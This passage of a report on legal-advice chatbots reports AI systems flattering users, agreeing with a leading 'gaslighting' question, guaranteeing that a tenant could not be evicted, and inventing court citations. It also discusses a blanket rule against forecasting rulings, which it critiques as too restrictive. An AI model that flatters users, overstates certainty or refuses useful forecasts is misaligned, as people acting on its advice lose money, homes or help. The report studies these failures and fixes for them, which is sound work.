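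Identifying an outcome tests reading, though it is not always trivial. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), on the UK Employment Tribunal, includes instructions for people who label outcomes. If a judgment states that "the claim is dismissed" after a full hearing that found no merit in it, they should record that the claim failed on its merits. If the text is too ambiguous to reveal the outcome, they should record that instead. A model that did this perfectly would be useful for compiling statistics, but would not have shown that it can predict outcomes.

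In categorisation, as in forecasting, the model doesn't see the result, but it reads facts that a judge usually wrote up after deciding the case. The judge may spend three paragraphs on a landlord's missing receipts because they determined the result. If judges tended to call a losing tenant's evidence "inconsistent", a model could learn to predict a loss whenever it saw that word, and score well on past cases. But the word would not appear in the papers that a tenant files before the hearing, so the model couldn't use it to forecast the result. Relying on a clue that works in the test but not in real use is called shortcut learning.

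Researchers often test a model's forecasts by backtesting, which means asking it to predict a past event as if it had not happened yet. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that the model may recall the outcome from its training text and so appear to have predicted it. Telling it to ignore later information doesn't work well, because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from after the event. Search tools can add to the problem by returning later documents despite a date filter.

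This leakage may be less severe for court decisions than for other events. *TEMPO* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% to 4.0% for legal outcomes, compared with 18.2% in one test of salary predictions, where the search tool found the actual contracts. The suggested reason is that legal reasoning relies on precedents that were available before the decision. These low rates are encouraging for test design, but they are not evidence that the forecasts are accurate. A model could also reproduce the outcome from its training data and justify it with precedents that all predate the decision.

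Results on difficult cases are modest even when the models could have remembered the cases. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, GPT-4o agreed with the court's actual decision 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%, where chance would give 50%. The researchers changed the names to make the cases harder to recognise, and chose appeals that had divided the judges, so models would probably do better on ordinary disputes. In Medvedeva and McBride's terms, this was still categorisation, because another model had summarised the facts from the published opinions. Zheng and colleagues' predictions of Supreme Court judges' decisions were also about past cases.

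None of these experiments scored forecasts that a model made before the court ruled. Researchers could record a model's predictions in pending cases and score them after the rulings, which would rule out both memory of the rulings and clues from the judge's wording. They would also need a simple forecast for comparison. If tenants win 70% of deposit cases in a tribunal, predicting "the tenant wins" every time is right 70% of the time, so a model with 72% accuracy would add very little.

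Such a test could also show whether models that predicted equal treatment in the discrimination scenarios are too optimistic about a sympathetic tenant.

### Confidence in numbers

A forecast is more useful with a probability attached, provided the probability is informative. Suppose two models forecast the same ten deposit disputes, and tenants win seven of them. The first model gives every tenant a 70% chance of winning. The second gives a 90% chance to each of the seven tenants who win and a 20% chance to each of the three who lose.

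The first model is perfectly calibrated, because it forecast a 70% chance of winning and 70% of tenants won. The second model forecast 90% for a group in which everyone won, an error of 10 points, and 20% for a group in which nobody did, an error of 20 points. Weighted by group size, its calibration error is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 13 points. Any tenant would still rather consult the second model, because only its forecasts distinguish strong cases from weak ones.

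The Brier score, which reflects both qualities, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. The first model scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10, or 0.21. The second scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²) ÷ 10, or 0.019. Ten cases are far too few for a real test, but the example shows why good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative.

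*Large Legal Fictions* found that language models, at least in their default settings, did not always predict their own tendency to state legal falsehoods with confidence. This finding concerns their confidence about present law, not about forecasts of future rulings.

Developers could estimate confidence from consistency, much as Liu and Cohan did, so that 14 matching answers out of 20 would count as 70%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's figures suggest that this would fail on hard cases. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times to 447 of the 500 questions, which would count as 100% confidence. Given its overall rate of agreement with the courts, those 447 answers could have matched the courts' decisions at most 59% of the time. Courts don't always choose the better argument, but a tenant who wants to know whether she will win needs to predict the court's decision, and 100% confidence would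 be far too high for that purpose.

### What "likely" means

Most chatbots express confidence in words, and most people prefer words to numbers. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people to turn 14 expressions, such as "almost certain" and "unlikely", into percentages. Each expression appeared in a sentence about somebody else's belief, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and participants estimated how probable Maria thought it was. The researchers chose facts about strangers so that participants would have no opinion about them. Individuals can differ considerably in how they read these expressions, but as a group the participants ranked them in a consistent order.

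Ten models then did the same task, and seven of them interpreted the expressions much as people did. The models had more trouble with general knowledge that they could check, such as the capital of Peru. Their estimates of the speaker's confidence depended much more than people's did on whether the statement was true. They confused the speaker's confidence with their own, just as the models in KaBLE confused a user's belief with the facts.

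In one of Belem and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that both described a finding as "probable". When the finding was that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. When the finding was that early vaccination increases the risk of autism, it wrote only that the study "suggests" a "possible link". Neither headline accurately conveyed its passage's degree of confidence, though readers may be glad that the second was weaker, because the claim about vaccines is false.

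The same thing could happen to legal advice. Suppose the tenant's solicitor writes, "It is unlikely that the court will award you the full deposit", and the tenant asks a chatbot to put the letter into plain English. If the model's own assessment is that tenants usually win such cases, it might write "you may not get everything back", which sounds much more hopeful. She would lose the solicitor's forecast without knowing that the model's assessment was different. Belem and colleagues tested models from 2024 on general knowledge, so it is unknown how often current models do this with legal letters.

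Even a well-chosen "likely" can be ambiguous. In a model's reply, "The landlord is probably liable" might reflect uncertainty about what the statute provides, uncertainty about whether the tenant damaged the carpet, or disagreement among judges in similar cases. Depending on which it is, the tenant can check the statute, look for photographs of the carpet, or decide whether the deposit is worth the risk of a hearing. A more helpful reply would identify the source of the doubt: "The law here requires landlords to justify deductions. If you can show that the carpet was already stained, I think you will probably win, though judges vary in how much proof they expect."

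## Evidence from deployed chatbots, users and legal experts

Experiments show how models answer questions that researchers choose, while journalists, courts and litigants have recorded what chatbots told people who might act on the answers. Most of the recorded mistakes are false statements of existing law, and only a few resemble the other category errors.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to help business owners find out which rules applied to them. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform. Five months later, The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that its answers about housing, workers' rights and business rules were often incomplete or wrong.

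When asked, New York City's AI chatbot answered that landlords do not have to accept tenants who receive rental assistance. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's own website, refusing tenants because of a lawful source of income has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot also told businesses that they could refuse cash, despite a 2020 city law, and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips.

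The answers about rental assistance and cash look like old law, or law from elsewhere, stated as current local law. US federal law does not generally require landlords to accept housing vouchers or shops to accept cash, so both answers would have been right in many American cities, and in New York before the city changed its rules. The answers alone don't show whether the model was relying on outdated or federal law. The answer about tips is harder to explain this way, because New York State banned the practice decades ago.

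Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but he kept the chatbot online. The city improved some answers and told users not to treat them as legal advice. That warning was little help to a landlord checking the rules, who still couldn't tell which answers were wrong. In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

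Journalists found that a government chatbot gave business owners illegal advice, and it stayed online for nearly two years after the first reports. Journalists who test a chatbot look for failures, so their examples cannot be used to estimate what share of ordinary questions it got wrong.

### Invented citations in court

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, records decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had invented. The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the judge asked about the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. He fined them and their firm $5,000.

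The list had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. It grew by about four cases a day until May and five a day after that. This growth doesn't show that models became less reliable, because more people may be using them, judges and opposing lawyers may be checking more citations, and Charlotin may be adding older decisions as he learns of them. Tests that give successive models the same requests, such as those by Liu and colleagues, are better evidence of whether models are improving.

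Charlotin's list probably misses most invented citations, because someone has to notice the problem, the court has to discuss it in more than a passing remark, and Charlotin has to hear about the decision. It also leaves out advice that never reaches a court. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) mentions two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Detection software makes mistakes, but if the figure is even roughly right, the list includes only a tiny share of the filings that people write with AI.

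Some entries are also uncertain or don't involve citations. In an Australian appeal from May 2023, the judges wrote only that an AI program may have helped the appellant. In Brazil, an electoral court fined a lawyer who had submitted a fable he wrote with ChatGPT.

An invented case is a hallucination and not in itself a category error. Charlotin uses a separate label for real cases that a filing misrepresents. Some of those filings might attribute a moral argument to judges who never made it, but the label doesn't distinguish this from an ordinary misreading. The filings also show only what a lawyer or litigant chose to submit, which may differ from what the chatbot wrote.

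### A settled case and a chatbot's advice

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer wants to hold OpenAI liable for legal advice its chatbot gave to someone else. Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon Life Insurance Company of America after it stopped her disability benefits. She settled in January 2024 and signed a release giving up any future claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her the release prevented it.

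National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) describes what Nippon alleges happened next. Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT said that he was and that her lawyers had dismissed her perspective. She fired them and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. A federal judge denied the motion on 13 February 2025, but she had already filed another lawsuit and later added Nippon to it.

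Nippon attributes at least 44 filings to ChatGPT and alleges that one of them cited an invented case, *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* The Illinois Supreme Court did decide an arbitration case with that name in 2011, so the invented part may be the citation or what the filing claimed the court had decided.

The judge ruled against reopening the case, but ChatGPT's role is still only an allegation. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America did not take part in the conversations. In its complaint (2026), it makes every allegation except those about its own actions "upon information and belief", which means that it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

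If the allegations are true, the exchange about gaslighting comes close to presenting a moral judgment as a legal one. A lawyer can treat a client dismissively and still be right that her release is binding. However, in National Law Review's account, ChatGPT never tells Dela Torre that her lawyer's manner made the settlement invalid, so she may have drawn that conclusion herself. ChatGPT also allegedly wrote that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. That would be a more serious legal argument, because pressure can sometimes justify setting a settlement aside, but it would need evidence.

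Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026) reports that it wants $10.3 million and an end to ChatGPT's legal services. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require.

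Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent, because it also praises ChatGPT for improving access to justice. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can help people without intending anything. OpenAI's argument is weaker when applied to the company, which is the defendant and can intend things even if ChatGPT cannot. Nippon would then have to prove what OpenAI knew and intended. Nippon alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations.

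The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. Even if Nippon wins, the court might find only that OpenAI practised law without a licence, which would not show that the advice was wrong.

### A forecast of no eviction

In November 2026, a 60-year-old Danish man, Klaus Elmfeldt, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. He alleges that he asked ChatGPT for help in March 2025, when his landlord demanded that he give up one of his two dogs. He also believed the landlord owed him money. According to El Balad's *استشارة قانونية خاطئة من ChatGPT*, he claims ChatGPT told him he could safely stop paying rent. He says it also told him that he could not legally end up on the street, because Danish rental law was completely settled on the point. It also allegedly drafted a letter telling the landlord he would stop paying. He lost his home in June 2026 and slept in a rented car with his dogs.

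If ChatGPT gave this advice, it presented a prediction as certain. It also seems to have misstated the law, because Danish landlords can generally end a lease when a tenant still hasn't paid after a written demand. Even an accurate statement of Elmfeldt's rights would not have justified telling him that he could not lose his home, because a court might have rejected his claim that the landlord owed him money, or he might have missed a deadline. A more careful answer would have explained the risk to him before he stopped paying rent.

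Emarat Al Youm's *صدّق نصائح «تشات جي بي تي».. فانتهى به المطاف مشرداً في الشارع* (2026) notes that no court has yet decided whether OpenAI is responsible. Elmfeldt's suit could produce better evidence than Nippon's about what a chatbot said, because he was the user. He alleges that he exchanged more than 41,000 messages with ChatGPT over eight months. If the full record reaches the court, it should show how he described his situation and whether ChatGPT ever qualified its advice. The short extracts in news reports come from his complaint and cannot show either.

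None of these cases clearly shows a chatbot presenting a moral opinion or a bill as existing law, possibly in part because such errors are harder to catch. A judge can look up a citation, and a journalist can compare an answer about rental assistance with the city's website. But a customer who reads "the company is liable because it took advantage of you" may never discover that the reason was moral rather than legal, especially if the company pays.

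### How users assign responsibility

Dela Torre allegedly asked a leading question and got the answer it suggested. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice this kind of agreement and whom they hold responsible for it. They focused on "dark patterns", which they define as manipulative or deceptive behaviour in conversation, whether or not the developer intended it. They showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply from a model.

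Participants often noticed an overconfident tone or unsupported agreement. They were more likely to miss flattery and politeness, which seemed like normal chatbot behaviour. Some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient. Overconfidence is probably harder to notice at home, where a user sees only one reply, than in a side-by-side comparison.

When the researchers asked who was responsible, different participants named companies and developers, the model, or users. Many described the responsibility as shared or unclear. These answers may disagree less than they seem to, because a participant who named the model might have meant that it caused the harm, while one who named the company might have meant that it should pay. To find out, researchers would need to ask separately who caused the harm, who deserves blame and who should compensate the user.

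The study had 34 participants, enough to show that people hold a range of views but too few to estimate how common each view is among chatbot users. Its scenarios were about manipulation in general, so it is weak evidence about whether people would act on a chatbot's legal advice.

### What legal experts want a chatbot to say

Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, asked legal experts how a chatbot should answer the public's legal questions. In August 2023 they held seven online workshops with 20 people, mostly practising lawyers, along with law teachers, law students and a researcher. They prepared 33 realistic queries, some adapted from a Reddit legal advice forum and others from cases familiar to a lawyer on the team. In one, a man whom police had questioned about a crime he didn't commit asks whether a court would accept his lie-detector results.

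Each expert saw 20 randomly chosen queries, picked two to four, and decided how a chatbot should respond and what that depended on. The researchers offered seven strategies, ranging from content warnings and refusals to recommendations of specific actions, and experts could also write their own. The group then discussed its choices for about half an hour.

From these discussions, Cheong and colleagues drew up 25 considerations in four groups. In the case of the tenant who wants her deposit back, they would include:

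- the user: where she lives, what help she can afford, and whether her account is complete and reliable
- the query: what her lease provides, how much is at stake, and whether she wants information or an opinion
- the AI's capabilities: whether it is accurate, whether the conversation is confidential, and who answers for bad advice
- the impact: how the answer could affect her and other people, such as the landlord

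The experts disagreed about how much a chatbot should do, but most preferred it to provide information without a definitive judgement. Nobody chose the content warning, and few wanted the chatbot to recommend actions. Experts who used AI more often were more willing to accept detailed, personalised answers.

Many of the experts thought a chatbot would be most useful if it asked follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. People often leave out facts that would change the answer, or ask about the wrong issue. For example, a tenant may ask whether her landlord broke the law when the more useful question is whether she has photographs of the carpet from the day she moved in. One expert objected that a chatbot that narrows down the facts and applies rules to them is starting to act as the user's lawyer.

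The experts' distinction between information and opinion only partly matches the distinction between legal, moral and speculative claims. The table shows how both distinctions apply to an invented answer to the tenant.

| Part of the answer | Information or opinion? | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Landlords here may deduct the cost of damage from a deposit." | Information | Legal |
| "The stain was there before you moved in, so he had no right to deduct anything." | Opinion | Legal, applied to the facts |
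| "You will probably win." | Opinion | Speculative |
| "You should file a claim." | Opinion | Advice, which depends on the law, her chances and her aims |
| "He treated you unfairly." | Neither, though the framework mentions ethical guidance as something users may want | Moral |

Several experts thought that a chatbot should never predict rulings or estimate a user's chances. This rule would prevent it from stating a forecast as settled, and would forbid advice like Elmfeldt's. But it would also withhold an answer the tenant needs to decide whether a hearing is worth the cost. A clearly labelled forecast would serve her better, if the model's forecasts are accurate enough to be useful.

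The experts had reasons to doubt that they would be. One recalled a religious federal judge in Washington state and recommended that Christian defendants begin their sentencing hearings before him with a prayer. That kind of information might improve a forecast, but it isn't law, and a model is unlikely to have it for every local judge.

The experts' caution comes partly from professional rules. Many American states ban people without a licence from giving legal advice but let them provide legal information. In Texas, for example, court staff may explain how to file a small claim, but not whether it would be better than another kind of lawsuit. These rules protect the public from bad advice, but critics argue that they also make legal help less affordable. The rules are therefore not good evidence that users are better off without an opinion.

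Cheong and colleagues recruited the experts through mailing lists and personal contacts. All but two were based in the United States, and they judged chatbots from 2023. The workshops are good evidence of what lawyers consider relevant, but 20 volunteers can't show what most lawyers think. The researchers didn't ask members of the public, who might care more about a direct answer. OpenAI funded the work through a grant programme.

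### How often category errors happen

Court cases and investigations can establish that an error happened, but not how often errors happen, because nobody counts the accurate answers. Even 2,184 court decisions could reflect a high error rate among a few users or a low one among millions. Surveys can estimate how many people notice errors or trust the answers, if the sample is large and representative. An expert panel provides evidence about how chatbots should answer, but not about how often they fall short.

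Estimating how often chatbots present one kind of claim as another would require a random sample of real conversations about responsibility, which mostly only the developers have. People with legal training would then label each claim as legal, moral or speculative and check whether the chatbot had presented it as such. The sample would have to be large, because a small one could easily contain no examples of a rare error. If 1% of answers contained such an error, the chance of finding none in 100 answers would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In 300 answers it would be about 5%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 answers with no errors.

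The reviewers would also need a rule for ambiguous sentences like "The company is responsible". They would find a high error rate even among answers that misled nobody if they counted every ambiguous sentence as an error, but they could miss the most common way of confusing law with morality if they ignored these sentences. They could show each answer to ordinary users, ask what they think the law requires, and count an error only when the answer has left them with a false belief about the law.

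## Methods for keeping the kinds of claim apart

To keep legal, ethical and speculative claims apart, developers can write rules for a model, control which documents it receives, split the user's question into several, or check the answer before the user sees it. The best-tested method below limits retrieval to the law in force on a particular date, but it helps only with legal claims.

### Written rules

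OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the update organizes the rules around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should be open about what they know and don't know, and should help users make their own decisions.

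Models should be objective by default. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because the user seems to want to hear it. A tenant plainly furious with her landlord should therefore get the same account of the law as a calm one. The rule also seems to let a ferry company tell its chatbot to present the company's side, and a customer who asks the chatbot who is responsible may not know about that instruction.

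The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* comes closer to distinguishing kinds of claim. Under its rules, models should answer factual questions plainly. On moral questions, they should usually describe relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side, except on wrongs that nearly everyone condemns, such as slavery. They should express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does. On legal, medical and financial matters, they should give useful information without giving regulated advice, and make its limits clear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the newest version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so these rules probably still apply in some form.

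The 2025 rules classify questions, so they may not prevent category errors within an answer. A model could follow the rule on moral questions by putting a statute, a custom and an opinion in one paragraph, and the reader still might not know which was which. The Spec's distinction between information and advice has the same limits as the one most experts in Cheong and colleagues' study favoured.

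According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If a user asked "How much compensation do I get for my landlord's illegal deduction?", a model that followed such guidance would ask whether the deduction was illegal before calculating anything.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. It also asks Claude to approach ethics as an open subject, much like an unanswered question of fact. That encourages humility, but the comparison could blur moral claims with speculative ones. Someone can be 70% sure that a company will pay and 70% sure that it should, but only the first claim can be checked against what the company does.

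Neither the 2025 Model Spec nor the constitution requires a model to mark each claim as legal, moral or speculative, and none of the October 2026 changes that Infobae describes adds such a rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* suggests that models explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgements, which would partly fill this gap. If OpenAI adopted such a rule, the choice of examples would matter. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers that several considerations support, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An example about a refund would have the same fault if the law, fairness and the likely outcome all favoured the customer. It would be more useful if the customer deserved the refund and would probably get it, but had no legal right to it.

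Rules matter only if models follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 of the Spec's clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%.

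These figures are weak evidence about category errors. Guo and Wolfe describe no score for separating legal, moral and speculative claims, and the test has fewer than three prompts per clause on average, most of them simple, everyday requests. The model that did the grading also received the highest score and may have favoured its own style, although people checked the grading instructions against responses they had labelled themselves. The test predates the August and October versions of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the latest version.

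*SpecEval* (2025), an outside test, includes an example of a model presenting a forecast as certain. A student who keeps failing asks for a comment guaranteeing success as long as they stay hopeful, and the model replies that success is "bound to come your way". Under the April 2025 Spec, models were meant to be optimistic without false cheer. A worried tenant might ask for a similar guarantee.

### Retrieval limited to the law in force

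A model cannot apply a repealed rule by mistake if it never sees the rule, provided that it relies on the documents it receives and not on its memory. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this idea on German statutes. Their software answers a question in five steps:

1. It finds the date of the events in the question by looking for text in the format of a date.
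2. It excludes every version of a statutory section that was not in force on that date.
3. The language model names the statute that applies.
4. The software finds the six passages most similar to the question, or the model chooses sections from the statute's table of contents.
5. The model receives the full text of those sections and writes its answer.

One of the test questions concerns an auditor who carelessly approved a company's false accounts in March 2020, costing the company €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The current cap for a company like this is €1.5 million, so a model that used the current law would wrongly answer that the auditor owes the full loss.

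Gemini 3 Pro Preview generated 697 question-answer pairs like this one from six statutes. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed them and kept 312. Of these, 115 depend on amendments made after the tested models' training data ended. Another 113 require an older version of a single section, and 84 require several sections, at least one of them in an older version.

Prior and colleagues tested five models, none of which answered all three sets. Each model worked in four settings: without sources, with web search, and with sections chosen in each of the two ways after filtering by date. The table shows the percentage of answers that got full marks for reaching the right conclusion.

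| Model | Questions | No sources | Web search | Date filter and similar passages | Date filter and table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Recent amendments | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Recent amendments | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law, one section | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law, several sections | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law, one section | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
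| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law, several sections | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older law, one section | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older law, several sections | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

The systems with a date filter beat web search in every row, by between 4 and 37 percentage points. The reason is clearest with ChatGPT-5.1, which got full marks for applying the right version of the law in only 17% of its answers with web search, compared with 73% to 75% when the software filtered by date. Prior and colleagues also split the questions about older law at October 2014. With web search, the average score for reaching the right conclusion was 0.20 to 0.24 lower for the earlier events, on a scale from 0 to 1. No other setting showed a significant difference.

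The filtered systems also searched a clean database of statutes instead of the whole internet, so the filter does not account for all of their gain over web search. To isolate its effect, Prior and colleagues reran some of the questions with the database but without the filter. They report a substantial drop in accuracy but give no figures.

The scores for answering without sources are probably too low, because the prompt still told models to rely only on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and to refuse if they lacked information. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions about a single older section.

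A model can also reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so a guess would often be right. Without sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40% of the time but never got full marks for its legal reasoning. With the date filter, it got full marks for reasoning in about half of its answers, and across all the models and question sets that share ranged from 7% to 53%. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers. A legal expert who independently graded 192 of them agreed closely with it on conclusions, but less closely on whether an answer cited the right provisions.

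Most people's questions would be harder for this software than the test questions, which state when the important events happened. In the Chinese nephew's inheritance case, for example, the software would have to choose among the dates of two deaths and a lawsuit. The method also needs a record of every past version of the law. Germany has no official, public, machine-readable database of these versions, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. They leave open whether the results extend to countries where court decisions make much of the law.

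Filtering by date can exclude a bill, because a bill has never been in force. But it doesn't stop a model from reading the correct statute and then adding a moral opinion or a forecast as if the statute supported it.

### Separate questions

A developer can split "Is the company responsible?" into three questions before sending it to the model. The first includes the facts, place and date, and covers only what the law provides. The second includes the facts and covers whether the company behaved wrongly, and on what principle. The third covers what is likely to happen and how confident the model is. Software then combines the answers under separate headings.

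The model should answer the legal and moral questions in separate sessions, so that neither answer influences the other. But it should have the legal answer when it predicts whether someone will win, since the strength of their claim affects the outcome. The prediction can also consider a judge's likely sympathies, as long as the legal answer leaves them out.

Asking separate questions is this report's proposal, and the evidence for it is indirect. Bhargava and colleagues used paired "likely" and "should" prompts to test whether models give different answers, but did not test whether asking separately improves either answer. In Nguyen and Salim's study, adding one sentence made models much better at reporting a user's false belief, so some confusion between tasks is easy to reduce. But Shapira and colleagues found that telling models to predict human decisions did not remove the disadvantage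 that came with post-training, so putting a forecast under the heading "What is likely to happen" does not ensure that it is accurate.

Asking separate questions also takes more computation, because the model has to answer three times. A final step that turns the three answers into smooth prose could undo the separation by joining them with "so" or "therefore". Leaving the answers under separate headings reads less smoothly but reduces this risk.

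### Fixed fields and labels

Another option is to make the model fill in a form before it replies, listing the place, date, source and its confidence for each claim. Software can then reject a legal claim with no place or date, and look up whether the source exists and was in force. This would catch a bill stated as law, such as the invented Automated Advice Act.

However, a compulsory source field may lead a model to invent a source. Similarly, GPT-5.4 invented version labels more often in the LexKairos test when it reasoned before answering. The form should therefore accept "unknown", and the developer should treat it as a valid answer that calls for a weaker claim.

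The confidence field has to mean something different for each kind of claim. For a forecast, it is the probability that the event will happen. For a legal claim, it might be the probability that a lawyer who checked the sources would agree. A moral claim has no outcome to compare a percentage with, and writing "80%" beside one would make an opinion look like a measurement. For moral claims, the field should instead contain the principle that supports the claim and the most serious objection to it.

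Labeling claims is simpler than using a form. The developer tells the model to split its answer into single claims, decide what kind each one is, and show this in the wording, for example by starting with "The law here is", "I think it is unfair that" or "I expect". Splitting the answer matters because one sentence often contains two claims, as in "The company is liable and should be ashamed", which needs a legal label and an ethical one.

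Labels can be wrong, and a wrong label may do more harm than no label. If a model marks "The company is liable because it took advantage of you" as law, the label makes the mistake look more authoritative. If a model labels 95% of claims correctly and its errors are independent, an answer with six claims has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of containing at least one wrong label. Liga and colleagues' test of whether models can name the standard behind a phrase did not include law, so it gives no error rate for this task.

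Claims that apply evaluative legal standards are even harder to label. Calling "The company did not take reasonable care" simply "legal" would hide the judgement it requires, and calling it "moral" would suggest that no court could rule on it. A fourth label, such as "a judgement the law leaves to the court", would describe it better. The model should then give its own view and its reasons. The boundary still won't be sharp, and a follower of Dworkin would put many more claims under the fourth label than a follower of Hart would.

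### A second pass for missing premises

Labels show what kind of claim each sentence makes, but not whether one sentence supports the next. The same model or another could check this in a second pass. It would find every conclusion about what someone should do, what they owe or whether they did wrong, and list the answer's reasons for it. A legal conclusion needs a legal rule among its reasons, and a moral conclusion needs a moral principle. If the right kind of reason is missing, the model would either add it, so that readers can question it, or remove the conclusion.

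The checker has to compare the kind of premise with the kind of conclusion, as well as look for a normative premise. "The company took advantage of you, so it is liable" would pass a check for a normative premise alone, because "took advantage" is a value judgement, but it makes the common error of drawing a legal conclusion from a moral claim.

A checker also has to avoid flagging ordinary advice. "You should photograph the carpet" needs no moral principle, because it assumes only that the tenant wants to win. A checker that flagged every "should" would produce many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are missing a premise, and a checker flags 80% of these and 20% of the sound answers. It would flag 40 faulty answers and 190 sound ones, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. If the model automatically rewrote every flagged answer, the answers might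 get worse overall.

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) built a more elaborate system called CHAL for debating "defeasible" questions, meaning those where better reasoning could overturn any position. Several models debate a question, and another rules on their objections to one another, including objections that a claim moves from "is" to "ought".

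Each debater keeps a record of its thesis, definitions, assumptions, evidence, claims, opposing positions and uncertainties. It rates the strength of each claim from 0 to 1 and lists what the claim depends on. No claim can be stronger than its weakest support:

strength of a claim ≤ lowest strength among its supports

Suppose a debater claims that an employer should pay for an injury. Its evidence that the employer knew about the danger has a strength of 0.9, and its assumption that employers who know about a danger should pay has a strength of 0.6. The claim's strength can be at most 0.6, but leaving out the assumption raises the limit to 0.9. The formula by itself therefore rewards the omission that Hume complained about, and the system depends on another debater noticing and attacking the gap.

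In the default setting, the strength of the thesis is the average strength of its n claims multiplied by n ÷ (n + 1). Three claims with an average of 0.6 give 0.6 × 3/4, or 0.45, while ten give 0.6 × 10/11, or about 0.55. This encourages debaters to find more arguments, which is reasonable in a debate, but it would be a poor guide to how confident a user should be, because seven more mediocre arguments don't make an employer's liability much more likely.

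CHAL's adjudicator scores logic and ethics separately, using one of eight systems of logic and one of six ethical systems. It then combines the scores with weights that the user chooses. When Giovannelli and Kent varied these settings, the adjudicator's values determined the overall direction of the debate. That is a reason to split the second pass into two questions: whether an argument lacks a moral premise, and whether the missing premise is any good. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant should agree on the first, which is a question of logic, but may disagree on the second.

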